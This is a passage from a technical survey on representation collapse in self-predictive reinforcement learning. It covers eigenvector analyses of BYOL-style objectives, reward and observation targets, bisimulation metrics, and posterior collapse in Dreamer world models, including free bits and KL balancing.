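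This view is also hard to reconcile with SPR, which did best when the target was as close to the encoder as possible. This is probably because SPR also learned from rewards and applied random shifts and brightness changes to each image independently. These changes kept the encoder from matching its target just by copying fine details of the image. Without them, SPR's scores depended much less on τ, which sets how closely the target follows the encoder.

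A slow start does extra harm to an agent that learns while it acts, because the agent collects data with a poor policy in the meantime. Schwarzer and colleagues raise this concern about EMA targets, citing earlier evidence that these targets can slow early training. SPR makes only about 200,000 updates, so a delay of several thousand would take up a few percent of its training. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest starting with a small τ and increasing it over time, but they did not test this because it would add another setting to tune.

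## What self-prediction learns when it does not collapse

According to the non-collapse theorem, the columns of the encoder's table stay as different from each other as they were at random initialization, but the theorem doesn't determine what they come to represent. Tang and colleagues showed that, in an idealized world, training tends to move the columns towards patterns that are easy to predict one step ahead. These patterns are eigenvectors of the transition matrix.

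### Patterns that one step only rescales

Each number in a latent state takes one value for every state of the world, so it forms a pattern u over the states. If T is the transition matrix, the product Tu is a new pattern. It gives, for every state, the average value of u one step later. Usually Tu and u have different shapes. An eigenvector is a pattern that keeps its shape, so that

Tu = λu

for some number λ, its eigenvalue.

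The transition matrix of the two-state world that switches with probability 0.9 has two eigenvectors. One gives A the value 1 and B the value −1. From A, the average next value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the eigenvalue is −0.8, which was also the best predictor's coefficient. The other gives both states the value 1 and has eigenvalue 1. Every transition matrix has this constant eigenvector, because the probabilities in each row add to 1. No eigenvalue of a transition matrix is larger than 1 in absolute value.

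A pattern that changes slowly, such as which of two rooms the agent is in, has an eigenvalue near 1. A pattern that reverses at almost every step has an eigenvalue near −1, and the alternating lamp from the earlier example has eigenvalue −1. If the eigenvalue is 0, as it is for the coin, the pattern's current value doesn't help predict its next one.

### The trace objective

Tang and colleagues add three assumptions to those of the non-collapse theorem. The k columns of Φ start out orthonormal (each has length 1 and they are at right angles to each other), so ΦᵀΦ is the identity matrix I and stays that way. All n states occur equally often. T is symmetric, so a move from one state to another is as likely as the reverse move.

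Let x mark the current state and x′ the next one. With equally frequent states, E[xxᵀ] = I/n and E[xx′ᵀ] = T/n, so the correlation between the state and the prediction error e is

E[x eᵀ] = (ΦP − TΦ)/n.

The best linear predictor makes Φᵀ times this expression zero, which gives

P = ΦᵀTΦ.

Putting both results into the encoder's update, and dropping a constant factor of 2/n, gives

dΦ/dt = (I − ΦΦᵀ) TΦPᵀ.

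The matrix TΦ holds the average next latent state for every starting state. The factor I − ΦΦᵀ removes the part of TΦ that a linear combination of the columns of Φ can reproduce. The encoder therefore moves towards the part that its columns can't yet express. It stops if the columns span the same space as k eigenvectors of T, because they can then reproduce all of TΦ.

The trace objective measures progress along this path:

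f(Φ) = Trace(PᵀP),

which is the sum of the squared entries of P. When T is symmetric, f changes at the rate 4‖dΦ/dt‖², so it rises whenever the encoder changes. If the columns are eigenvectors, f is the sum of their squared eigenvalues. Its maximum therefore comes from the k eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, or from any rotation of them.

Under these assumptions the prediction loss equals (k − f)/n, so raising f is equivalent to lowering the loss. A low loss requires predictable features when latent states can't shrink, but the loss is a poor guide when they can.

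But an encoder that learns predictable features can still leave out what matters. The lamp and the coin together have four states, and the eigenvalues are 1 for the constant pattern, −1 for the lamp, 0 for the coin, and 0 for whether the coin matches the lamp. An encoder that outputs two numbers reaches the maximum of f by storing the constant and the lamp. A third number cannot increase f, whatever it stores. Selective collapse can therefore occur even when the trace objective is at its maximum.

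### One feature in the two-state world

With a single feature, the encoder's table is one column of length 1, and an angle θ describes it completely. A has the latent value cos θ and B has sin θ. In the world that switches with probability 0.9, the best predictor is p = 0.1 + 0.9 sin 2θ, so the trace objective is

f = (0.1 + 0.9 sin 2θ)²

and the angle changes at a rate proportional to

0.9 cos 2θ (0.1 + 0.9 sin 2θ).

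This rate is zero at eight angles. The table shows four of them, and the other four have the same values with both signs reversed.

| θ | Value of A | Value of B | p | f | Nearby runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | approach |
| 93.2° | −0.06 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | move away |
| 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 | −0.8 | 0.64 | approach |
| 176.8° | −1.00 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | move away |

Runs that start near either eigenvector converge to it. From a random starting angle, the encoder ends up constant about 54 percent of the time and separates A from B about 46 percent of the time. A small difference in starting values can change the outcome. An encoder that starts with A at 1 and B at 0 becomes constant, while one that starts with A at 0.995 and B at −0.1 ends with opposite values for the two states. The constant encoder has the higher f, so complete collapse gets the best possible score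 in this example.

Tang and colleagues instead write that, in this example, a run starting near the lower eigenvector ends at one of the points that are not eigenvectors. Their own theorem rules this out, because f starts close to 0.64 on such a run and never falls, whereas at those points p = 0 and f is at its minimum of zero. Their appendix also swaps the two coordinates of these points, and p is 0.2 at the coordinates it lists. Their more general warning that training need not reach the top eigenvectors does hold.

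The lower eigenvector survives because its eigenvalue is negative. To get from −0.8 to 1, p would have to pass through zero, and f would have to fall first. In the world that stays put with probability 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.8, so p is always positive and can reach 1 without f falling. The single feature therefore drifts to the constant pattern, as in the earlier example of the theorem's limits. For any symmetric T that connects all the states, a single feature can settle only on the constant pattern or on the one with the most negative eigenvalue.

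A second feature solves the problem, because at most one direction can become constant, as explained earlier.

### Worlds that run differently in reverse

Few environments have symmetric transitions. For example, a cup that falls off a table doesn't jump back up. Without symmetry, f can decrease during training. Tang and colleagues simulated the exact equations on 100 random worlds and found that f rose smoothly when T was symmetric. With an asymmetric T, f sometimes dipped, but in most worlds it still ended far above its starting value, though not always at the maximum.

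They also constructed a three-state world in which self-prediction barely improves:

| | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| from 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| from 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Self-prediction uses one table to describe both the future and the past. A feature that describes the future should group states 1 and 2, which have the same future because their rows are equal, while a feature that describes the past should group states 2 and 3, which have the same past because their columns are equal.

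Bidirectional self-prediction uses two tables, Φ and Φ̃. The value of the current state in Φ predicts the value of the next state in Φ̃, and a second predictor works backwards, from the next state in Φ̃ to the current state in Φ. Each direction has a stop-gradient target and its own best linear predictor, so neither table can collapse in the theorem's sense. The new objective is

f̃ = Trace((ΦᵀTΦ̃)ᵀ(ΦᵀTΦ̃)).

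The objective f̃ never decreases, even when T is not symmetric. The proof requires the columns of T to add up to 1 as well as the rows, which keeps all states equally frequent after a step. At the maximum, the tables hold the top singular vectors of T. These come in pairs, where one vector groups states by their futures and the other by their pasts. In the three-state world, f̃ rose steadily over 100 random starts, while the objective of ordinary self-prediction mostly stayed near its initial value.

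Two tables don't remove the constant pattern, which has the largest possible singular value, 1. With one feature per table, they make the outcome in the original two-state world worse, because Φ and Φ̃ can now have different signs. This removes the barrier at p = 0, and almost every run ends with both tables constant.

Tang and colleagues then added backward prediction to a neural network agent and tested it on the 30 DMLab tasks. Scores rose on some tasks by as much as 0.4, where 1 is the gap between random play and a human player, but fell on about as many others. Overall, the agent's performance was comparable with and without backward prediction. These results, from three runs per task, are weak evidence that bidirectional prediction helps in practice, despite its stronger theoretical support.

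### Adding the action

The predictors discussed so far do not receive the agent's action, but those in most real agents do. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024) analysed the difference this makes in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*. They call the version without actions BYOL-Π and the version with a separate linear predictor for each action BYOL-AC.

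Each action a has its own transition matrix Tₐ. The analysis assumes that the agent chooses all actions equally often, that every Tₐ is symmetric, and that all of them share the same eigenvectors. A pattern then has one eigenvalue λₐ per action. BYOL-Π ranks patterns by the square of the average eigenvalue, and BYOL-AC by the average of the squares. The two are related by the usual formula for a variance:

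mean(λₐ²) = (mean λₐ)² + variance(λₐ).

BYOL-AC therefore gives extra weight to patterns that different actions change in different ways.

Suppose the two-state world has two actions, one that stays in the current state and one that switches to the other. If the policy picks each action with equal probability, the next state is equally likely to be A or B. The pattern that separates A from B has eigenvalue 1 for staying and −1 for switching. These average to 0, so BYOL-Π gives the pattern a score of 0, but BYOL-AC gives it the maximum score of 1. A predictor given the action can predict the next state perfectly, but without the action it can do no better than chance.

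Khetarpal and colleagues also tried the variance on its own, in an objective called BYOL-VAR. It subtracts the BYOL-Π loss from the BYOL-AC loss, which selects only patterns that distinguish between actions and leaves out anything that evolves the same way whatever the agent does, such as the time of day.

All three objectives amount to compressing a transition matrix. For BYOL-Π, the compressed matrix is ΦPΦᵀ, and its smallest squared error is

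‖T − ΦPΦᵀ‖² = ‖T‖² − f.

BYOL-AC does the same for every Tₐ, and BYOL-VAR for the differences Tₐ − T.

To test what the features are useful for, the researchers generated random worlds with ten states and four actions, learned four features in each, and fitted state values, action values and advantages as linear functions of those features. A state value is the expected future reward from a state, an action value is the expected future reward after a given first action in that state, and an advantage is the action value minus the state value. The table shows the mean squared errors over 100 runs.

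| | BYOL-Π | BYOL-AC | BYOL-VAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| State values | 6.32 | 6.48 | 10,005.53 |
| Action values | 8.31 | 8.01 | 10,005.97 |
| Advantages | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

BYOL-Π and BYOL-AC were about equally good for values, and their difference on action values was within the margin of error. BYOL-AC was clearly better than BYOL-Π for advantages, which an agent needs to compare actions. BYOL-VAR was best for advantages but useless for values.

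With neural networks, BYOL-AC did best on three of four MiniGrid tasks and tied with BYOL-Π on the other. It also beat BYOL-Π at balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, and matched it on a third classic control problem. Each result is an average over ten runs. BYOL-VAR struggled on all four MiniGrid tasks. Khetarpal and colleagues attribute this to the subtraction, which lets a network lower the BYOL-VAR loss by raising the BYOL-Π loss, and the network does that by discarding features that predict what happens under the policy.

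### Predictable patterns and useful ones

The errors of about 10,000 probably come from the constant pattern. If the reward follows a pattern with eigenvalue λ and the discount factor is γ, the state values follow the same pattern multiplied by 1/(1 − γλ). The table gives this multiplier for γ = 0.99, next to the pattern's score in the trace objective.

| Eigenvalue | Score λ² | Factor in state values |
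|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 1 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 9.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.8 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The constant pattern has the same eigenvalue for every action, so its variance across actions is zero and BYOL-VAR drops it. This pattern can't distinguish between states, but it can serve as the intercept of a value function. Without it, a linear function of the remaining features can't represent the average level of the values. With γ = 0.99, that level is 100 times the average reward, so one would expect a squared error near 10,000.

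The table also shows that predictable patterns are not always useful. Slow patterns are both predictable and useful, but a rapidly alternating pattern scores high on the trace objective while contributing little to values over a long horizon.

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, asked which features an agent should learn before it knows its reward, if it must then act on that reward without further training. The best features were the same for random goals, dense random rewards and scattered sparse rewards. In deterministic environments with a discount factor near 1, they capture long-range, slowly varying information, broadly as self-prediction does. With a discount factor near 0, they are the eigenvectors of T*T with the smallest eigenvalues, where T describes moves between state-action pairs and T* describes them in reverse, whereas self-prediction on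 a symmetric T selects those with the largest. These results hold for policies that stay close to a reference policy, so they may not describe an agent that improves a great deal. They still show that no fixed ranking of features by predictability can suit every horizon.

### Whether to keep the constant pattern

Many anti-collapse regularizers subtract the mean of each latent dimension before measuring how strongly the dimensions correlate. *R2R2* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conflicts with self-prediction. Subtracting the mean turns a constant vector into zero, so it deletes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The paper regards that eigenvector as information about the global dynamics. Its regularizer penalizes the products of different latent dimensions without centring them first, and a second term keeps the standard deviation of each dimension from falling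 below 1.

The algebra is correct, but the interpretation is doubtful. Every transition matrix has the constant eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, so this eigenvector can't carry information about any particular environment. The standard penalty also subtracts the mean only within its own calculation, so the latent states that the agent uses keep their mean. Song and colleagues note that the network's bias weights could restore a missing constant, though they expect this to make training less efficient.

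Leaving out the centring might help for a different reason. The average product of two dimensions is their covariance plus the product of their means, so an uncentred penalty discourages the encoder from storing a large constant in several dimensions at once, which a centred penalty allows. The uncentred penalty also pushes latent states towards Tang's assumption that the uncentred columns are orthogonal.

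Song and colleagues tested the regularizer on 11 simulated robot tasks with five runs each, mainly in agents that make 20 training updates per environment step. Reusing data this much reduces the experience an agent needs but encourages overfitting. The scores below are scaled so that 1 is the average score of each row's unmodified agent with one update per step.

| Agent, 20 updates per step | Without R2R2 | With R2R2 |
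|---|---|---|
| TD7 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| TD7 with layer normalization | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| SimbaV2 with self-prediction | 1.34 | 1.38 |

TD7 includes self-prediction by design, but SimbaV2 does not. SimbaV2 scored 1.20 without self-prediction and 1.34 with it, which accounts for most of the gain in the last row. The further increase to 1.38 is well within the uncertainty. With one update per step, R2R2 raised TD7's average only from 1.00 to 1.06, and TD7's score on one task, humanoid walking, fell by more than half, although runs on that task varied widely.

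These results support the regularizer as a whole more than the argument about centring. Song and colleagues compared the scores of centred and uncentred versions only on a task with a trotting dog, where the uncentred version did better. On a task with a running humanoid, effective rank stayed high without centring, but with centring it fell almost as far as it did with no regularizer. If they computed that rank from the latent states without subtracting their mean, a growing mean could explain part of the fall.

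### Without the idealized assumptions

Some of the spectral results also hold outside the idealized setting, as the earlier test with larger training steps showed. In further simulations by Tang and colleagues, an EMA target still increased f, though no longer steadily. A target frozen at its random starting values increased f much less.

Predicting several steps ahead changes how strongly training favours each pattern. For a prediction n steps ahead, Tⁿ replaces T, and each eigenvalue λ becomes λⁿ. At five steps, the horizon that SPR uses, an eigenvalue of 0.9 becomes 0.59 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.03. Patterns whose eigenvalues are small in absolute value have almost no influence on training. The alternating lamp keeps its full influence, because its eigenvalue is still −1 after five steps. An even number of steps makes every eigenvalue positive or zero, so in the two-state world a single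 feature that predicts two steps ahead always ends up constant.

The assumption of a fixed policy is harder to drop, because T depends on the policy. As the agent improves, the eigenvectors of T change, and features that suited the old policy may not suit the new one. Conditioning on actions should reduce this problem, since the matrices Tₐ describe the environment and stay the same when the policy changes. In their linear experiments, Khetarpal and colleagues found that the features from BYOL-AC were much more robust to changes in the initial policy than those from the other two objectives.

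The evidence for neural networks is indirect. The DMLab, MiniGrid and robot experiments compare scores, and some also measure how widely the latent states spread, but neither measurement shows that the networks learn eigenvectors. BYOL-AC's better scores fit the theory, but receiving the action also makes its predictor's task easier, which alone might explain the scores.

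## The view that latent states must be tied to rewards, values or observations

An encoder can avoid collapse and maximize the trace objective, yet still fail to represent a coin that the agent's reward depends on. The second view therefore holds that self-prediction needs an external target, one the encoder doesn't produce, such as a reward, a value or an observation. The encoder cannot make such a target easier to predict by changing the latent states.

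### Three conditions

Ni and colleagues state the view as conditions on the encoder f, which maps the agent's history h of observations and actions to a latent state z = f(h).

- Reward prediction: E[r | h, a] = R(z, a) for some function R.
- Next-latent prediction: P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a).
- Observation prediction: P(o′ | h, a) = P(o′ | z, a).

In each case, forecasts from the latent state and the action are as good as forecasts from the whole history. A constant encoder trivially meets the second condition, so Ni and colleagues call a representation self-predictive only if it also meets the first.

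The lamp and the coin show how the conditions differ. Suppose the agent must say which side of the coin is showing and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer.

| The encoder records | Reward prediction | Next-latent prediction | Observation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | fails | holds | fails |
| the lamp | fails | holds | holds |
| the coin | holds | holds | fails |
| both | holds | holds | holds |

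Next-latent prediction rules out none of the four encoders. Reward prediction requires the encoder to keep information about the coin but not the lamp. Predicting the next observation requires it to keep only the lamp, because the side of the coin showing now doesn't help predict the next flip. An encoder that has to reconstruct the current observation, as in many world models trained on pixels, must keep both.

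The usual squared loss is stricter than the second condition. An encoder that records the coin meets the condition, but its squared loss still includes the variance of the flip. Ni and colleagues proved that the squared loss is an upper bound on the ideal loss, and that the two are guaranteed to agree only in deterministic environments. In a random environment, a change to the encoder that lowers the reward loss can therefore raise the latent loss.

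### Recovering the reward from values

SPR and many similar agents combine self-prediction with learning the optimal action values, and never predict rewards. Ni and colleagues proved that this combination makes separate reward prediction unnecessary, provided that next-latent prediction holds and the value estimate Q(z, a) is exact for every history and action.

The optimal action value is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Rearranging that equation gives a reward function that needs only latent states:

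R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′)]

Next-latent prediction ensures that the average over z′ is correct, and the exact values ensure that both terms are correct, so their difference must be the true expected reward.

For example, let the agent receive a reward of 1 whenever the lamp is on, with γ = 0.5. The value is 4/3 when the lamp is on and 2/3 when it is off. The formula gives a reward of 4/3 − ½ × 2/3 = 1 for on and 2/3 − ½ × 4/3 = 0 for off. A constant encoder can't produce two different values, so it can't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

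The theorem describes an agent that has finished training. Early in training, the value estimates are wrong, and value learning can destroy features. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that training on both losses together converges.

### Bounding the error in values

Real losses never reach zero, so it matters how bad a model with a small loss can be. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) answered this in *DeepMDP* for a latent model with two losses. The reward loss is the absolute difference between the actual and predicted reward. The transition loss is the Wasserstein distance between the actual and predicted distributions of the next latent state, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In a deterministic world, this is the distance between the predicted and actual latent states.

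Let L_R and L_P be the largest values of the two losses over all states and actions. For a policy that acts on latent states, the true action value Q and the model's action value Q̄ satisfy

|Q(s, a) − Q̄(f(s), a)| ≤ (L_R + γK L_P) / (1 − γ)

where K limits how much the model's values can change per unit of latent distance. Because of K, shrinking the latent states does not improve the bound. At one hundredth of the scale, L_P is a hundred times smaller, but the values have to change a hundred times faster, so K L_P stays the same.

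A second result concerns pairs of states:

|Q(s₁, a) − Q(s₂, a)| ≤ K‖f(s₁) − f(s₂)‖ + 2(L_R + γK L_P) / (1 − γ)

If both losses are zero, two states with different values cannot share a latent state. With a constant encoder, the latent distance and L_P are both zero, so the bound on the difference between two states' values is 2L_R/(1 − γ). If rewards for the same action range from 0 to 1, the best constant prediction is 0.5. L_R is then 0.5 and the bound is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. No two values can differ by more than that with these rewards, so the bound adds no information.

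### When rewards are rare

Agents can't minimize the largest loss over all states, so they minimize an average over the states they visit. Gelada and colleagues proved that the first bound also holds for averages, but averaging makes a constant encoder look much better. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 on one step in a thousand. A model with a constant latent state that always predicts zero reward has an average reward loss of 0.001 and no transition loss. With γ = 0.99, the bound on its average value error is 0.1, which is also the average true value, so the model has missed all of the value.

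If the agent has never found a reward, the constant encoder has zero loss. The bound is still correct, because a policy that never receives a reward has zero value in every state, but the bound doesn't help the agent find a better policy.

Gelada and colleagues found that training can tend toward the constant solution even when rewards are frequent. Their agent earned reward for running clockwise around a track, which it saw as 32 by 32 pixel images. Early in training, gradient descent tended to settle near an encoder that output zero everywhere, which they call "an easily-discovered local optimum". After a few thousand updates, the encoder moved away from this optimum, which raised the transition loss slightly but greatly reduced the reward loss. They report that leaving the optimum is often much harder in complex environments such as Atari games. Their transition loss used an online target,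 which probably made the problem worse.

### Bisimulation distances

A related method tells the encoder how far apart latent states should be. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. In the game Asteroids, for instance, two screens that differ only in the colours of the rocks are bisimilar. Since exact equality is a brittle test, researchers use a distance instead. For a fixed policy it is

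d(s₁, s₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γW(s₁, s₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the expected rewards, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, measured with d itself. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), by Zhang and colleagues, trains an encoder whose latent distances match d.

Bisimulation distance comes entirely from differences in reward. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, proved that no two states can be further apart than the largest difference in expected reward divided by 1 − γ. If the current policy receives no reward in any state, every distance is zero. In that case, a bisimulation loss pushes all latent states together, while a reward loss only fails to oppose collapse.

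Their remedies were a limit on the length of latent vectors, a curiosity reward based on prediction error, and a loss for recovering the agent's actions from latent states. They tested these on a pole-balancing task with the range of rewarded angles cut to one percent of the usual. DBC failed, while a standard agent without bisimulation succeeded as long as the observations contained no added noise. But DBC's recorded failure was an explosion of the latent states, not a collapse, and limiting the length of the vectors fixed it. On a task where a car has to climb a hill, no agent without the curiosity reward learned anything. That may be due to poor exploration, so the experiments support the theory of collapse only indirectly.

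*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the distances above zero by replacing each actual reward with a random draw from a predicted distribution whose variance has a fixed minimum. Two draws almost always differ, so the expected distance stays positive even where all rewards are zero. But if the predicted distribution is the same in every state, the draws separate bisimilar states as much as any others, so the spread they preserve doesn't reflect which differences matter. The agent outperformed earlier methods on simulated robot manipulation and maze tasks, though it also used a new exploration bonus.

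### What an auxiliary label protects

The external target can be something other than a reward. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers any label p(o) that a second network must compute from the latent state. Its "No Unhealthy Representation Collapse" theorem assumes a deterministic environment and perfect training, so that the next latent state and the label are always predicted exactly. Under these assumptions, two observations must have different latent states if their labels differ now or would differ after some shared sequence of actions.

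To prove this, suppose two observations have the same latent state. After the same action, the predictor gives the same next latent state for both, and since it is always right, the next observations also share a latent state. Repeating the argument shows the same for any sequence of actions. The label network then gives both the same label every time, so their labels can never differ. The proof doesn't require stop-gradient or an EMA target, and Yu and colleagues used neither.

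One test of the theorem used images containing zero to eight objects. One action adds an object and the other removes one. The label is a reward, which is 1 for exactly four objects and 0 otherwise. The label has only two values, but the theorem predicts at least nine different latent states. For example, images with two and three objects both earn 0, but after one object is added to each, only the image that had three earns 1.

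The encoder formed nine clusters, one for each count. It collapsed to a single cluster when trained with the latent loss alone, and it separated the counts only roughly, into zero to two, three to five, and six to eight, when trained with the reward loss alone. The comparison is not exact, because the reward-only run needed a much smaller learning rate to converge. Yu and colleagues also chose to plot the moments when the clusters were tightest. At other times the clusters sometimes spread into large blobs, which the theorem allows because it does not require equivalent observations to share a latent state.

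A separate network could not recover the objects' shape, colour or position from the latent states. None of these affects the count, so the encoder didn't need them to fit the label or the dynamics. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward with 256 random linear functions of the image, the network could recover position and some of the colour and shape, but the latent states no longer grouped by count. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this second case, because the environment redraws the objects' positions at every step, and an encoder that records them can't predict its next latent state exactly.

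The guarantee also sets no minimum distance between latent states, so two states that differ by a millionth satisfy it, although a planner could hardly distinguish them. If the label is a reward that never appears in the data, the label is constant and the theorem permits complete collapse.

### Noisy observations and sparse rewards

Ni and colleagues trained otherwise identical agents on values alone, on values and next latent states, or on values and next observations. In the MuJoCo tests with 16 to 256 added noise dimensions, latent prediction held up best, and the agent that learned from values alone did worse than even the agents that predicted observations. This surprised the researchers, because that agent had no need to model the noise. A value target alone evidently gives the encoder too little guidance. On Ant, a four-legged robot, all the methods did much worse with 128 noise dimensions.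 The scores are averages over 12 runs of 1.5 million steps.

On the 20 MiniGrid tasks, observation prediction worked best. The agent trained on values alone again did worst on average over nine runs per task, and adding latent prediction helped significantly. Ni and colleagues had expected this order because the tasks are deterministic and the observations are clean and fairly small. On Atari, where the observations are large images, Gelada and colleagues found that latent prediction worked better than either reconstructing the current frame or predicting the next one.

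Ni and colleagues also trained encoders to predict rewards instead of values, and kept the value loss from changing the encoders. With latent prediction, these agents did much worse than those whose encoders learned from values, but with observation prediction they did about as well or slightly worse. One likely reason is that the reward is zero almost everywhere in MiniGrid, while the value rises as the agent gets closer to the goal, so values distinguish many more situations.

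### Wear and fouling in a jet engine

Training on reward can also make an encoder discard information its operators care about. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) examines this in a simulated turbofan engine with two hidden quantities, wear and fouling. Wear builds up slowly. Fouling is a layer of dust and deposits that masks the wear in the sensor readings until the agent cleans it off. Because the simulator gives the true values of both quantities, the researchers could check what each encoder had kept.

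An encoder trained by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, tracked the fouling, which the policy had to react to, but lost the wear. A JEPA trained only on the sensor data recovered the wear better but missed the fouling. This fits the spectral theory, in which self-prediction favours slow patterns, although the theory assumes a much simpler system than this engine. The results also show that the two kinds of training can fail in opposite ways without either encoder collapsing completely.

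The best combination was to train the JEPA first, freeze its encoder and then train the policy with PPO. This matched ordinary PPO on the default reward and recovered more of the wear. The equal reward is puzzling if the frozen encoder discards information about fouling. Either the encoder keeps enough of that information for the policy to use, or the policy can earn the default reward without tracking fouling closely.

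## Reconstruction-based world models and the collapse of their stochastic latent variables

The best-known world models learn to reconstruct the observation, which serves as an external target. But part of their latent state is random, and training can leave that part with no information about the observation. Researchers call this failure posterior collapse.

### The recurrent state-space model

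*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM) for an agent called PlaNet, which uses the model to search for good action sequences. The later Dreamer agents kept the RSSM design but train a policy on sequences that the model generates.

Each latent state combines a deterministic memory h with a stochastic latent z. Four components produce and use them at step t:

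- The memory hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) is a recurrent network that takes in the previous latent state and action.
- The prior p(zₜ | hₜ) predicts the stochastic latent from memory alone.
- The posterior q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) gives a distribution for the same latent once the observation is available.
- The decoder p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) reconstructs the observation from both parts.

Another network predicts the reward. During training, the model draws zₜ from the posterior. When it simulates the future, it has no observations, so it draws zₜ from the prior.

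A purely stochastic model has trouble retaining information for long, because it passes all of it through a random draw at each step. A purely deterministic model can't represent several possible futures. Hafner and colleagues tested both alternatives on six simulated control tasks and found that each part of the RSSM mattered. Without the stochastic part, the agent did not learn. They suggest this is because the tasks look random to an agent that cannot fully observe the initial state, or because the noise leads to more robust plans.

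### The loss and its two solutions

The training loss, summed over time steps and averaged over draws from the posterior, is

L = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + β KL(q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)).

The first two terms penalize poor predictions of the observation and the reward. With the usual Gaussian decoder, the first term equals half the squared pixel error plus a constant.

The third term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly the prior predicted the posterior. It is the average, over values drawn from the posterior, of the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior probability. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

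The alternating lamp and the coin from earlier show the two ways to make this term zero. Suppose z records both. The memory contains the lamp's last state, so the prior can learn to predict its next state with certainty. The lamp then adds nothing to the KL term, even though z still records it.

No prior can predict the coin. The posterior gives probability 1 to the side that came up and the prior gives it 0.5, so the KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence falls to zero only if the posterior ignores the coin and also gives each side a probability of 0.5. The decoder must then output a blurred average of heads and tails. Training favours this outcome if the blur adds less than 0.69β to the reconstruction loss.

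A KL term of zero can mean either perfect prediction or a discarded observation. A positive value is also ambiguous. If the posterior has mean 1 and variance 1 for every observation, while the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats even though z carries no information.

### Free bits and KL balancing

PlaNet's remedy was to stop penalizing KL values below a threshold F. This technique, called free bits or free nats, replaces the KL term with max(F, KL). For two Gaussians with variance 1 whose means differ by d, the KL divergence is d²/2. With a threshold of 1 nat, the loss behaves as follows.

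| Difference in means | KL | Loss with free bits | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

When the means differ by 1, the KL term pulls neither towards the other, so the posterior can keep half a nat of unpredictable information without penalty. PlaNet set the threshold at 3 nats, which is enough to encode the outcomes of four fair coin flips (2.77 nats) but not five.

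The slope of the KL term is also zero when the means are equal. Free bits remove a reason to discard the observation, but only the reconstruction and reward terms can push a collapsed posterior to recover. Below the free-bits threshold, the KL term doesn't improve the prior either, so small prediction errors can remain at every step.

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, presented DreamerV2, which replaced PlaNet's 30 Gaussian numbers with 32 variables of 32 categories each. It also introduced KL balancing:

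0.8 KL(sg(q) ‖ p) + 0.2 KL(q ‖ sg(p)),

where sg is stop-gradient. Both terms have the same value, but the first trains the prior to predict the posterior and the second makes the posterior easier to predict. If two Gaussian means differ by 1 and nothing else acts on them, the prior's mean covers four fifths of the gap. With the ordinary KL term they would meet halfway. This matters most early in training, when the prior is still poor and pulling the posterior towards it would discard useful information.

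Hafner and colleagues scaled the whole KL term by 0.1 on Atari and by 1 on continuous control. In a test on 55 Atari games, KL balancing improved the score on 44, lowered it on 6 and made little difference on 5. Removing balancing cut the average score from 0.25 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 is the human world record and higher scores count as 1. Replacing the categories with Gaussians cut it from 0.25 to 0.19. These scores don't measure what z contains, and Hafner and colleagues attribute the benefit of balancing mainly to a more accurate prior, on which the policy trains.

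DreamerV3, described by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, combines the two remedies. Its KL terms are

1 × max(1, KL(sg(q) ‖ p)) + 0.1 × max(1, KL(q ‖ sg(p))).

In DreamerV3, the dynamics loss trains the prior and the representation loss trains the posterior. The dynamics loss has ten times the weight of the representation loss, up from four times in DreamerV2. The two losses always have the same value, as *HarmonyDream* (2023) points out, so both stop producing gradients when that value falls below 1 nat.

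Earlier versions of Dreamer needed a different KL weight for each kind of environment. Detailed 3D scenes needed a large weight so that the model would drop irrelevant detail, while games in which single pixels matter needed a small one. Hafner and colleagues report that combining free bits with a small representation loss made one setting work for both. DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, though it also changed many other parts of the agent.

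DreamerV3 also mixes a uniform distribution into the prior and the posterior with a weight of 1 percent. Without this mixture, the KL term can spike when the prior gives almost no probability to the category the posterior selects. With 32 categories, the mixture limits the KL divergence of each variable to about 8 nats.

### How the stochastic latent becomes idle

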